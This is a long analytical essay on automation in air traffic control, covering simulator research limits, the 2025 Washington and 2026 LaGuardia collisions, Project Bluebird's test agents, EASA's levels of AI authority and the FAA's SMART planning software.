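Controllers who supervise automation also have to decide when to step in. In a late-1990s experiment reported in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods explained the rules of a future system like Free Flight to working controllers, pilots and airline dispatchers and presented them with situations that might arise in it. Controllers who intervene early have little evidence that anything is wrong and take away the freedom the system was meant to provide, but if they wait for better evidence, they may have too little time left to use it. Better warnings would ease this dilemma but wouldn't remove it, because predictions made further ahead are less certain.

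Experiments on recovery don't point to one best division of work. According to Ruskin and colleagues, taking people out of an automated task altogether can make it harder for them to recover when the system fails. But performance may also suffer when a person and a machine both work out options for the same problem, perhaps because the person then has to compare them too. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025) studies another arrangement, in which the automation handles some flights and the controller handles the others. This would keep controllers practicing, though mainly on their own flights. If the automation failed, they would still have to take over aircraft they had only been watching.

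Researchers know less about skill loss among controllers than the frequent warnings about it suggest. The National Research Council noted this gap in 1998, and the simulator experiments have not filled it. Willems and Truitt's controllers monitored traffic for a total of one hour. They could lose track of aircraft in that time, but they would not forget how to separate them. Much of the research that Ruskin and colleagues cite on fading manual skills is about pilots.

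*Operator selection for human-automation teaming* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2024) examined whether manual skill predicts how people respond when conflict-detection software fails. Participants showed their skill by judging whether pairs of aircraft were in conflict. This kind of study can help an employer decide whom to hire or train further, but it compares different people at one time. To measure skill loss, researchers would need to test the same controllers before and after months or years of using the automation, and preferably compare them with colleagues who had not used it.

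### Small samples and frequent failures

Few controllers can be spared for experiments, so samples are small. Suppose 12 controllers each use an aid that unexpectedly misses a conflict, and three of them miss it too. The best estimate is that 25 percent of controllers would miss it, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 57 percent. Repeating the test with the same people adds less than it seems to, because after the first failure they know that the aid can fail. Small samples also make it easy to overlook a real effect, so the lack of significant differences between Zingale and colleagues' displays is weak evidence that the displays work equally well.

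Some participants differed from the people who would use the tools. Retired controllers may be out of practice, and trainees haven't yet formed the habits of experienced controllers. Westin found experienced controllers slightly more consistent than trainees in how they classified and approached a conflict, so a tool that imitates its user might suit experienced controllers better than the trainees' results suggest. Participants in his simulations also handled more traffic than controllers do today, sent instructions by data link and couldn't change an aircraft's altitude, which is one of the most common ways to separate two aircraft.

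Failures are also far more frequent in experiments than in service, because researchers can't wait months for one. If an aid catches 80 percent of conflicts, a controller who meets ten in an hour sees two failures. An aid in service might miss one conflict in 1,000. At ten conflicts a shift, its user would see a failure about once every 100 shifts, and might see none for the first few months. Participants in experiments also often know beforehand that the aid can fail. In an earlier analysis of the question Rein and colleagues studied, Wickens and Stephen Dixon included only experiments in which researchers had warned people that the aid was imperfect or let them experience its errors in training.

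Experiments with frequent failures probably underestimate how often people would miss a rare one, since participants have good reason to keep checking. Other conditions may inflate the miss rate, because controllers in a simulator are often using a new tool in unfamiliar airspace, without a colleague beside them or the informal checks they have developed at work. Nobody has measured how far these biases offset each other, so a miss rate from a simulator can't be applied to a control room. Comparisons within an experiment are more dependable, because the same controllers face the same artificial conditions throughout. Two separate experiments support one such finding, that monitors lose track of heavy traffic.

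## The Washington collision of 2025 and the LaGuardia collision of 2026

The simulator experiments mostly measured whether controllers noticed a conflict. On January 29, 2025, a tower controller at Reagan National Airport in Washington noticed one 20 seconds before the collision, with the conflict alert sounding, but the two aircraft still collided. Fourteen months later, a jet landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport hit a fire truck, and the tower's equipment gave no alert.

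### The last two minutes at Washington

PSA Airlines flight 5342, a CRJ regional jet with 64 people on board, was approaching runway 1 from the south. The controller asked its crew to circle to runway 33 instead, which would leave more room for departures. The new path crossed the route of an Army helicopter flying south along the Potomac. The helicopter's pilot was taking an annual test with night vision goggles, and an instructor was handling the radio.

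One controller was working two positions, one for airplanes and one for helicopters. Airplanes and helicopters used separate frequencies, so both crews could hear the controller but not each other. The controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, and the instructor replied that he had it in sight and asked for "visual separation." Under this procedure, a pilot who can see another aircraft takes over responsibility for staying clear of it, and no minimum distance applies.

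The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

| Seconds before the collision | In the tower | In the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| About 110 | Controller approves visual separation | The aircraft are about 6.5 miles apart |
| About 90 | Controller has 12 aircraft, five of them helicopters | |
| 26 | Conflict alert begins | |
| 20 | Controller asks the helicopter crew if they have the CRJ in sight | |
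| 19 | | TCAS gives the jet's crew a traffic advisory |
| 17 | Controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the CRJ | A helicopter pilot's microphone button blocks most of the message |
| 15 | Controller approves visual separation again | Instructor says he has an aircraft in sight |
| 7 | Conflict alert stops | |
| 6 | | Instructor tells the pilot to move left |
| 5 | Another airliner calls, and the controller answers it | |
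| 1 | | The jet's crew pull up |

The alert started again as the aircraft collided, about 278 feet above sea level. All 67 people on board the two aircraft died.

### A question in place of an instruction

FAA rules make a safety alert the controller's first priority once the controller recognizes that two aircraft are dangerously close. The controller tells the pilot where the other aircraft is and, if feasible, gives a maneuver, ending with the word "immediately." The NTSB concluded that either crew could have avoided the collision if the controller had given them a safety alert with an instruction.

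The controller's question did not include the jet's position or an instruction for the helicopter crew. The instructor had probably been watching the wrong aircraft since the first call. Five airplanes were approaching from the south, and at night each was only a point of light. He had also missed the word "circling" because of poor radio reception. In the previous year, only 5 to 7 percent of northbound arrivals had landed on runway 33, so he had little reason to expect a jet from that side. When the controller asked again, the instructor seems to have thought the question was about an airplane heading for runway 1, off to his right. He told his pilot to come left, the side Flight 5342 was on, and added, "I think that's why he's asking."

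The controller did follow his question with an instruction, but the transmission was partly blocked, and only "PAT," the start of the helicopter's call sign, and "CRJ" got through. Even the full message would have told the crew to pass behind an aircraft they had probably misidentified. An instruction to turn or climb doesn't depend on the pilot looking at the right aircraft. Neither does a TCAS resolution advisory, but the jet was too low to receive one.

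NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy testified to Congress, in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, that the question took less mental effort than a safety alert. A proper alert would have required the controller to work out the jet's direction and distance from the helicopter and choose a safe maneuver while several other aircraft waited for him.

There was also little time for an instruction to work. By the response times in the FAA's 2007 study, a radio exchange and the start of a climb would have used up the 20 seconds that the jet had left when he asked his question. The helicopter had a better chance. It was flying at 74 knots, or about

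74 × 6,076 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 125 feet a second,

so if it had slowed or turned enough to reach the jet's path two seconds later, it would have been roughly 250 feet short of the collision point. The NTSB's conclusion is therefore reasonable, but it depends on a crew acting almost at once.

### One warning for three kinds of conflict

Three algorithms can trigger the tower's conflict alert, one for conflicts along straight paths, one for conflicts involving maneuvers, and one for aircraft that are already close together. All three produce the same sound, the same flashing "CA" beside both aircraft, and the same entry in a list, so the controller has to judge how serious the conflict is from other information.

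Alerts were common at the airport. Investigators heard an alert in the background of 18 controller transmissions in the 30 minutes before the collision. One alert can last through several transmissions, so there may have been fewer than 18 alerts. Radar replays of the last 18 minutes showed five separate activations. Controllers told the NTSB that they often got alerts for aircraft on diverging paths, and that an alert could continue after they had dealt with the problem.

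Visual separation probably makes these alerts harder to judge. If a helicopter crew can see a jet and plan to pass close behind it, the alert may sound even though the plan is working, and it would sound the same if the crew were watching a different jet.

The NTSB cited the FAA's 2007 study of nuisance alerts, and *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wilson, 2026), a presentation to the board on the controllers' performance, called desensitization "a concern." But this accident is weak evidence of desensitization. The controller responded about six seconds after the alert began, and he spent part of that time finishing an exchange with another helicopter. Homendy cited a study in which experienced tower controllers took an average of 14 to 204 seconds to detect various abnormal events. The controller also remembered finding the conflict during his own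 scan, so it is unclear how much the alert prompted his response.

The NTSB recommended that the FAA make alerts more noticeable and informative according to the severity of the conflict, and then train controllers to use them. It expected this to reduce mental effort and speed up responses to the most critical alerts. In this case the controller responded with little delay, so a severe-conflict warning might have helped more by indicating that visual separation was failing and that he should take over. Nobody has tested whether it would have changed what he said.

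An FAA manager testified that available software improvements could give each algorithm its own color or sound. These would be only a rough guide to severity, because two aircraft that are close but moving apart may be safer than two that are farther apart and converging. A display based on the time left before a collision would be more useful. In 2007, FAA researchers had proposed grading alerts by urgency.

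The alert also went silent for seven seconds just before the collision. It stopped eight seconds after the controller approved visual separation for the second time, so he could easily have taken the silence to mean that the problem was over, though there is no evidence that he noticed it. A controller who knows that alerts often continue after a conflict is resolved might find it especially reassuring when one stops.

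### Help that was available in the tower

The controller had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, when he was handling 10 aircraft. He thought about asking for a separate helicopter controller, but one helicopter left and the work became manageable. He told investigators he would have asked if two more had arrived. The total later rose to 12. In the last three minutes he made about 7.7 transmissions a minute, up from about 4.5 earlier, and he spent 60 percent of the last two minutes speaking or listening to pilots.

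Under the tower's procedures, the two positions should normally be separate until 9:30 on weekday evenings. The collision happened at about 8:48 on a Wednesday, and the tower had separated them for only about 80 minutes that day. Three certified controllers were on a break, and the supervisor agreed that he had enough people to split the positions.

Some controllers preferred to combine the positions when helicopter traffic was light, because they could see all the traffic and didn't have to coordinate with a colleague. That advantage is doubtful when one person is handling seven airplanes and five helicopters. The NTSB concluded that the positions should have been separate at the time, and that a separate helicopter controller might have given the Army crew an earlier and more useful traffic advisory.

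An assistant controller was supposed to watch for conflicts, but she was writing down what the helicopters were doing. The NTSB thought the note-taking could have waited. The supervisor, listening over a loudspeaker, did not remember hearing the alert. He remembered the tower working only one helicopter at a time, but the radar and radio records showed as many as five.

The supervisor had been in that role for more than two hours without a break. The NTSB judged that this had probably made him less alert, citing an experiment in which people took longer to detect complex conflicts after 90 minutes. The inference is plausible, but nobody measured his alertness. The controllers' two-hour limit did not cover supervisors, and the NTSB asked the FAA to set limits for them too.

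It also asked for a tool to help supervisors assess risk as conditions change, and for towers to record why they combine positions. Washington's tower had once required supervisors to log such decisions, but had dropped the requirement by June 2024. Without a record, the next supervisor may just leave the positions combined, as this one did. Investigators could not find out why his predecessor had combined them.

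### Depending on pilots to see each other

The official findings cover much more than the controller's actions. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins the probable cause with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway approach. It also cites the FAA's failure to review the route and act on earlier recommendations, and the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation. Other causes included the helicopter crew's failure to stay clear of the jet, the tower team's high workload, the lack of safety alerts, and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of possible altimeter errors. The helicopter was above its route's 200-foot limit, probably because its altimeter read about 100 feet too low.

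Without visual separation, controllers had to keep a helicopter and a jet 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically. Doing that all day would have meant holding many helicopters and sometimes sending landing jets around for another approach. A former manager said the tower relied on pilots' visual separation "99% of the time."

This arrangement gave controllers false confidence. An experienced Army instructor told investigators that he had sometimes reported traffic in sight before he could see it, because he knew it was far away and he might have to wait if he didn't. The NTSB thought the instructor on the accident flight probably had the same habit, since he answered the controller almost immediately. His reply sounded like a statement of fact, but it may have been little more than a routine way to get permission to continue.

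Pilots also find it hard to see another aircraft in time, even when they are looking. The NTSB cited a model in which an unwarned pilot, in daylight and with the aircraft closing at 120 knots, reaches an 85 percent chance of seeing the other aircraft only 12 seconds before a collision. The Washington collision happened in the dark, with the aircraft closing at about 200 knots.

In a 2022 bulletin, the FAA warned controllers not to assume that their duty ended once pilots knew about each other. It told them to "Take positive control. Take action." The Washington controller still had the authority to direct both aircraft after he approved visual separation. But the procedure usually worked, so he had little practice at recognizing when he needed to intervene.

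### The crossing at LaGuardia

At 11:37 p.m. on March 22, 2026, Jazz Aviation flight 646, a CRJ-900 operating for Air Canada, was landing on runway 4. Seven emergency vehicles were waiting to cross the runway on their way to another aircraft near a terminal. One of the two controllers on duty in the tower was coordinating the emergency, so the other was giving instructions on both the runway and ground frequencies.

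According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), another transmission blocked the vehicles' first call to the tower, 77 seconds before they got permission to cross. The controller cleared Truck 1 "and company" to cross almost two minutes after he had cleared the jet to land.

| Time | Truck and controller | Jet | Red lights at the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:36:51 | Truck 1 is stopped about 460 feet from the runway | 1.2 nautical miles from the crossing | Turn on |
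| 11:37:04 | Controller clears the vehicles to cross | 4,400 feet away | On |
| 11:37:07 | Truck 1 repeats the clearance and starts moving | 3,700 feet away | On |
| 11:37:12 | Controller speaks to another airplane, then tells Truck 1 to stop | 2,550 feet away | On |
| 11:37:17 | Truck 1 has passed the stop line at about 24 mph | Main wheels touch down | On |
| 11:37:20 | Controller tells Truck 1 to stop again | Begins braking | On |
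| 11:37:21 | Truck 1 is almost at the runway | Still braking | Go out |
| 11:37:24 | Collision | Last recorded speed 104 mph | Off |

Both pilots died, and six other people had serious injuries.

The controller tried to reverse his own clearance within about eight seconds. When he first told the truck to stop, it was still about 400 feet from the runway and moving slowly. But a member of its crew told investigators that he heard "stop stop stop" without knowing whom it was for. He understood only when he heard the call again with the truck's name, and then noticed that they were on the runway. At the second call, the truck was just over 100 feet from the runway and traveling at 29 mph, or about 42.5 feet a second. It would reach the edge in about

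100 ÷ 42.5 ≈ 2.4 seconds.

The first call came directly after an instruction to another airplane, which may have made it harder to tell who should stop. The NTSB has not said whether this caused the confusion.

### Why the tower had no alert

LaGuardia's surface surveillance system, ASDE-X, combines radar with signals from transponders and other sensors. It shows controllers a map of aircraft and vehicles and should sound an alert when it predicts a runway conflict.

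None of the seven emergency vehicles had a transponder, so the system relied on radar to find them. They were standing close together, and their radar echoes repeatedly merged and separated. The display showed only two targets for the seven vehicles. The system could not establish a reliable track for Truck 1, so it could not compare the truck's path with the jet's, and it gave no alert.

Insurance Journal's *NTSB Cites LaGuardia's Runway Safety System in Collision That Killed 2 Pilots* (2026) reported that the system "failed to activate." The preliminary findings suggest that it lacked usable data, not that a part had broken. Technicians had completed its weekly maintenance the day before. For a controller, though, the effect was the same as that of the missing visual alert at Überlingen.

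Transponders on the trucks might not have prevented the collision. Truck 1 started moving only 17 seconds before impact, so an alert based on its movement could not have come earlier. The controller called for it to stop about five seconds after it started moving. An alert might have gained a few seconds, but only if the system could detect and confirm the movement faster than he did. The alert would have sounded in the tower, so he would still have needed to reach the truck's crew by radio.

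Another safeguard at the crossing worked. Red runway entrance lights set into the pavement face drivers and pilots approaching the runway, and ASDE-X turns them on when an aircraft is about to land or take off. For this, it needs to track only the aircraft on the runway or approaching it, so the lights came on correctly even though it could not track the trucks.

### A red light against a controller's clearance

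When the controller cleared Truck 1 to cross, the lights had already been red for 13 seconds. They stayed red for another 14 seconds after the truck started moving. The crew therefore had the controller's permission to cross while the automated lights were signaling them to stop.

Under FAA rules, red runway status lights take priority over a controller's clearance. EAA's *What Are Runway Status Lights?* (2017), from an association of aviation enthusiasts, explains that pilots must obey clearances unless that would mean crossing red entrance lights. The FAA (2012) likewise told drivers to stay where they are if a clearance conflicts with the lights, and to tell the controller why. When the lights go out, a driver still needs a clearance to proceed.

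The FAA's *Runway Status Lights* nevertheless calls the lights an "advisory system." In practice the driver needs both a clearance and unlit lights to cross, so either the controller or the machine can stop the crossing. The term is misleading if it suggests that the driver may choose between the red light and the clearance.

The case for giving the lights precedence is stronger than the case for giving it to TCAS. A crew that follows a wrong resolution advisory could fly toward another aircraft, but a driver who obeys a wrong red light only stops before the runway, which is normally safe. The driver loses time, and even a short delay can matter to a fire crew. A failed light also doesn't authorize anyone to cross, because the lights never give permission to go.

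The rule alone does not ensure that people obey it. OPSGROUP quotes an FAA safety alert warning that flight crews had several times ignored red lights after a controller cleared them to proceed. According to OPSGROUP, controllers don't know whether the lights are red, so they can contradict the lights by accident, just as they can contradict a TCAS advisory. Only the driver knows about both the red lights and the clearance, and the driver has to stop and question the controller on a radio channel that may already be busy.

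The lights at LaGuardia went out about three seconds before the collision. They are designed to turn off two or three seconds before an aircraft reaches the crossing, so that traffic isn't held longer than necessary. Truck 1 was almost on the runway by then, so the change probably came too late to influence its driver. The early shutoff is still a good reason for the rule that unlit lights do not mean "go."

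### What remains undetermined

Nobody has yet established why the controller cleared the trucks across the path of a jet he had cleared to land, or why the driver of Truck 1 went past the red lights. The preliminary report does not establish whether the driver saw the lights, misunderstood them or decided that the controller's clearance took precedence. It also does not establish whether the jet's pilots noticed the clearance to cross, although their cockpit recorder picked it up about 20 seconds before the collision.

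Staffing has become a larger issue since then. The NTSB had said that having two controllers in the tower was consistent with the schedule for that shift. In August 2026, ABC7 New York's *2 air traffic controllers left early on night of deadly LaGuardia plane collision* reported an FAA finding that two others had left work an hour early that night. The FAA moved to fire them (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Moves To Fire LaGuardia Controllers*). With more staff, one controller might not have had to work both frequencies, but the FAA's finding does not show that the two controllers' early departure caused the collision. In April 2026, Newsday reported that the NTSB's final report was expected in 12 to 24 months.

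## AI agents and traffic-planning software in air traffic control, up to 2026

The tower equipment at Washington and LaGuardia could only warn controllers, who chose every instruction themselves. Researchers in Britain are testing software that chooses the instructions, so far only in simulation. The FAA has begun using AI to plan traffic hours or days before controllers handle it.

### Project Bluebird's agents

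Project Bluebird is a partnership between NATS (Britain's main air traffic control company), the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for AI) and the University of Exeter. CANSO's *Propelling the application of artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (2021) announced £3 million of public funding for five years. The partners built a "digital twin", a detailed simulation of UK airspace and of the invented sectors in which NATS trains its controllers. An agent in the twin receives the traffic data and sends instructions to simulated aircraft without using a radio.

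*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the agents. One, Hawk, follows a decision tree that its developers wrote from interviews with experts, instructors' comments and training materials. It uses one set of rules to keep aircraft apart and another to find shorter routes and earlier climbs to cruising altitude. Hawk chooses one instruction at a time, without planning later ones.

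Falcon plans each flight's whole path through the sector:

1. It looks for the most efficient path for an aircraft entering the sector, written as a series of points with an altitude at each.
2. It identifies the aircraft that constrain this path, then the aircraft that constrain those, and so on.
3. It adjusts all these paths together with an evolutionary algorithm, which generates many variations, keeps the better ones and uses them to generate the next batch.
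4. It favors safe, efficient paths, and requires each aircraft to leave the sector at the agreed altitude.

Neither agent is a language model, and neither learned to control traffic from data. Both are probably easier to predict than most systems now called AI agents.

### An examination for software

New NATS trainees take a five-month basic course that includes about 30 simulator exercises. Carvell and colleagues held 15 workshops with working controllers and instructors to adapt the course for software. They kept most of the material on safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighboring sectors, but left out radio communication and "human factors", which covers qualities such as resilience after a mistake. An agent that passed would therefore have met part of the standard for a beginner, who still needs much more training before handling real traffic.

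The examination worked much as it does for trainees. Each agent controlled traffic in three half-hour exercises that NATS normally keeps hidden until the test. An instructor watched each run, graded every competency on a four-point scale and wrote a report justifying the grades. A certified assessor then read the three reports together and marked each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The assessor could overlook a small, isolated error but not a repeated flaw in technique. There was no pass mark, but a candidate had to be satisfactory in every competency to pass.

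| Agent and date | Satisfactory in | Unsatisfactory in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Nothing | All four competencies |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Hawk improved because its developers used the written reports. In the first round, the assessor noted three aircraft that had not reached their agreed altitudes, and plans that dealt with only one conflict at a time. The developers changed the rules so that Hawk found conflicts earlier and positioned aircraft in advance. But the study describes only one set of three test exercises. If Hawk was retested on the same exercises, its developers already knew much about the hidden test, and some of the improvement may not carry over to other traffic.

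A test that depends on instructors' opinions is useful only if the instructors agree. At least seven of them independently graded each of 19 runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. On a scale called Kendall's W, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement, they scored 0.64. The average correlation between two instructors' rankings was 0.59. These figures are almost the same measurement, since for *m* instructors

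average correlation = (*m*W − 1) ÷ (*m* − 1),

which gives 0.58 for seven. Carvell and colleagues call the agreement strong. It is far better than chance, but two instructors could still rank some runs quite differently, which is a good reason to have an assessor review several reports. The instructors were as consistent about the agents as about the trainees.

A third agent, Mallard, is at an earlier stage of testing. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on a small number of basic exercises with isolated conflicts. Mallard had not yet been put through the full course or formally reviewed by instructors.

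### Failing on safety without losing separation

The assessor failed both agents on safety, although no aircraft lost separation. For Hawk, the assessor counted one unsafe instruction and six failures to "ensure" separation. Trainees learn to ensure it by giving instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more and something goes slightly wrong.

Suppose one of the two head-on jets has to climb above the other. An agent predicts that the climbing jet will be 1,000 feet higher while the two are still 8 miles apart, so it clears the jet to climb all the way. The jets are closing at 16 miles a minute. If the pilot starts the climb 15 seconds late, the jets will be 4 miles closer when they reach that vertical distance, and

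8 − 4 = 4 miles

is less than the 5-mile minimum. A well-trained controller would stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other jet until the two had passed, or would turn one of them first. In most runs of the simulation both methods would produce the same clean record.

That record also covers only an hour and a half. With no loss of separation in that time, the true rate could still be as high as about 2 an hour (3 ÷ 1.5). The instructors judged the method as well as the outcome, which let them find weaknesses that had not yet shown up in the agents' results.

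The fail-safe method matters even more if a person is supervising the agent. When every instruction stays safe without a follow-up, the supervisor can be distracted, or take a minute to understand the traffic, with little risk. Otherwise, safety depends on the agent's next instruction, and the supervisor has to notice within seconds if it doesn't come.

The partners next aim to run a live "shadow" trial, in which an agent works with real traffic data without controlling the traffic. Aerospace America reported plans to feed an agent real-time information in 2026. Such a trial would expose the agent to real weather and pilots, but once the agent and the controller chose different instructions, the aircraft would follow the controller's. The researchers would have to return to the simulation to see how the agent's plan would have turned out.

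### Tools that controllers know how to doubt

NATS controllers already use software that predicts conflicts, and they don't expect it to be right every time. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed work in two UK operations rooms, sat in on simulator training and talked with 12 controllers for about an hour each. One controller recalled that "at least half" of the potential conflicts a tool showed for a climbing aircraft were never conflicts. Another said a tool was "90%" right, and was careful with the rest after being caught out before.

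In Procter and Rouncefield's account, these controllers work safely with imperfect tools because they know where the tools fail. The researchers call this knowledge a tool's "trust contours". For example, a controller might accept a tool's predictions for level flights but check its predictions for climbs by hand. Controllers learn this from their own experience and from colleagues on the same "watch", the team that shares their shifts. Different watches use the same tool in different ways.

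This explains more than a single trust rating would, but it relies on controllers' self-reports. Nobody tested whether they could tell false warnings from true ones. Controllers also learn a tool's weaknesses by encountering them repeatedly, so they would know much less about a failure that happens once a year. If an update changed where the tool fails, some of what they had learned would become misleading.

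*Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) compares trust in tools with trust in people and institutions. A controller who knows a colleague's style well relies on shortcuts and unspoken agreements, which can get aircraft through a sector faster. With a newly qualified colleague, the same controller spells out intentions and works more formally. The two can work together at all because they trust the training and testing that qualified them both.

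An examination like Bluebird's could eventually give an agent a comparable qualification, but not the months of working together that let controllers relax with a particular colleague. An agent would also have to adapt as people do, for instance by noticing when the next sector's controller is too busy to negotiate.

Procter and Rouncefield expect that either the agent will control the sector and a person will step in when its choice looks wrong, or the person will control the sector and the agent will make suggestions. They warn that people who supervise an agent may lose their own controlling skills. UK controllers must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified for a sector, and regulators would have to decide whether hours spent watching an agent count. Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating people between roles and having them continue hands-on control. Rotation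 would keep people in practice generally, but they might get little practice with any kind of traffic that the agent always handled.

### What controllers wanted to see

In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while they watched Hawk and Falcon at work. When a controller selected an aircraft, the display circled the other aircraft the agent was taking into account. For Falcon, it also drew the planned paths. A list in the corner showed recent instructions.

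The circles helped controllers find mistakes. Hawk marked one aircraft as relevant because another was catching up with it at 12 knots, which the controllers called "basically nothing". If the two had been 10 miles apart, the faster one would have needed

(10 − 5) ÷ 12 × 60 = 25 minutes

to close to the minimum distance, and by then they might have left the sector. Without the circles, a controller would have seen only an unnecessary instruction, and could have guessed wrongly at the reason for it.

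Controllers found Falcon harder to understand than Hawk, although it showed more of its plans. Falcon plans for chains of aircraft, so the display for one flight can include others that would never come near it. Hawk was usually easy to understand, but controllers were baffled when it kept steering one aircraft that could have resumed its own navigation.

These controllers wanted an agent to pick out the right aircraft, make plans that they could follow in live traffic, and control to a professional standard before they would trust it. That standard included acting early and not giving needless instructions. When an agent repeatedly failed to plan ahead for a pair of aircraft, one controller described "a sort of increasing amount of negativity towards it." Even if an agent's behavior was safe and understandable, the controllers would not trust it if it fell short of what they considered good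 controlling.

It is hard to tell how much of this is sound judgment and how much is preference. Late planning is a weakness, and the examiners had criticized Hawk for it too. But strategic conformance also affects acceptance, so controllers may mark down a safe solution because it isn't their own. The findings are preliminary, and the controllers only watched and commented, so the sessions don't show whether the display would help a controller stop a bad instruction in time while also talking to pilots.

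### Europe's levels of AI, and ARGOS

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which writes the EU's aviation safety rules, sorts AI systems by how they divide authority with people. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning defines three levels, each with two sublevels.

| EASA level | What the AI system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyzes information | Makes every decision and carries it out |
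| 1B | Suggests decisions or actions | Chooses whether to use the suggestion |
| 2A | Carries out tasks the person has assigned to it | Directs the system and can override all of it |
| 2B | Works with the person toward a shared goal, and can decide and act | Supervises, shares authority and can step in |
| 3A | Decides and acts | Steps in when alerted |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | Has no role in individual decisions |

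An agent that makes suggestions to a controller would be at level 1B. One that controls a sector would be at 2B if the controller supervises it continuously, and at 3A if the controller waits for an alert. The difference between 2B and 3A depends partly on what the controller actually does. A controller who is supposed to supervise a 2B system but has lost track of the traffic is in much the same position as one at 3A, but without an alert designed to regain their attention.

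The concept paper gives guidance for levels 1 and 2 only, and it isn't binding. EASA published its first proposal for detailed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. It planned a second proposal to apply the general requirements to particular parts of aviation. The UK left EASA at the end of 2020, so NATS would need approval from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority. Carvell and colleagues intend to discuss with the regulator how it might formally approve such agents.

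Carvell and colleagues consider ARGOS, a EUROCONTROL prototype, the closest any system has come to automating controllers' decisions. EUROCONTROL is developing it at its Maastricht center, which handles high-altitude traffic over part of northwestern Europe. ARGOS is meant to work out instructions for flights and handle simple traffic automatically. Carvell and colleagues report that it was not yet in operation and relied on rules of thumb instead of the latest AI methods. Engineers can usually find out why a rule produced an instruction, so this reliance on rules isn't necessarily a defect.

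Carvell and colleagues also write that today's tools don't suggest what action to take. This is too sweeping, because software was suggesting runways and landing orders to American approach controllers in the 1990s. The claim is closer to the truth for tools that help controllers keep aircraft separated en route.

### What SMART predicts

The FAA's new software works much further ahead. In June 2026 the agency gave Air Space Intelligence, an American software company, a 12-year contract worth $875 million, according to Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026). The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes the two linked systems the contract covers. One estimates how much traffic is coming and how much the airspace can handle. The other, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), uses those estimates to recommend changes to schedules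 and routes before aircraft take off.

The FAA began using SMART around Washington on September 21, 2026. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing. *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026), citing New York Times coverage, reports that staff at the FAA's national command center in Virginia pass SMART's recommendations to towers and other facilities, where controllers can follow or ignore them.

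SMART mostly finds clashes between schedules and capacity, such as too many arrivals in the same quarter of an hour. Officials often call these "conflicts", which can give the wrong impression. AeroXplorer's *The US Is Building an AI Brain for Its Skies* quotes Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, who went further and said controllers could remove a conflict up to two hours before it happened by slightly changing a flight path.

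For two particular aircraft, that would be very hard. If software misjudges a jet's average speed of 480 knots by just 1 percent, then after two hours its predicted position is wrong by

0.01 × 480 × 2 = 9.6 nautical miles,

almost twice the en route minimum. A five-minute delay at the gate shifts the jet by 40 miles. The same errors matter much less to a forecast of how many aircraft will be in a sector, because some arrive early and others late. URET, which did look for conflicts between pairs of aircraft, looked only 20 minutes ahead.

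The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* calls the software a "planning layer" and states that controllers "remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely separated." The published descriptions are consistent with this, since the software sends no instructions to pilots and FAA staff have to review its recommendations.

The best evidence that such software works comes from airlines. Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines use a program from the same company that suggests more efficient routes. The airline says this saves about a million gallons of fuel a year, according to OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026). But an airline only has to find good routes for its own flights, while the FAA has to divide the airspace among all airlines. The best route for one flight may be full if everyone gets the same suggestion.

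### The dispute over the rollout

The controllers' union told FLYING Magazine that it had not been involved in designing, testing or introducing SMART (Daleo, 2026, *FAA's Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union*). In the 1990s, by contrast, controllers helped develop URET and the arrival tools. The union does not oppose automation in general. In April, WYSU (2026) quoted its president, Nick Daniels, welcoming technology that handles "more of the routine" so that controllers can handle "more of the critical."

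Airlines helped develop SMART, and their trade association praised the contract in June. But days before the launch, airlines still could not find out whether they could opt out, according to a Politico report summarized in Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed* (2026). Other critics told NPR that SMART would not solve air traffic control's bigger problems, though the NPR article, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026), does not dispute that efficiency could improve. One of those problems is a shortage of controllers, which better schedules would not fix.

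In an October 9 letter published by Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026), members of Congress asked the FAA to pause SMART. They had seen no safety evaluation, and several sources had told them that frontline staff got a few days' notice or none. Don Beyer of Virginia was one of the six members leading the effort. A week earlier, Graham (2026) had reported in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that a conversation with the head of the FAA eased some of Beyer's worries.

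The letter mentions recent incidents in which AI systems behaved unpredictably, but these have limited bearing on software that only makes recommendations. Its concern about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, is more relevant, especially for overworked staff. It also asks whether the FAA completed a formal safety assessment and whether it shortened any reviews to meet the launch date. These questions don't show that the FAA skipped anything.

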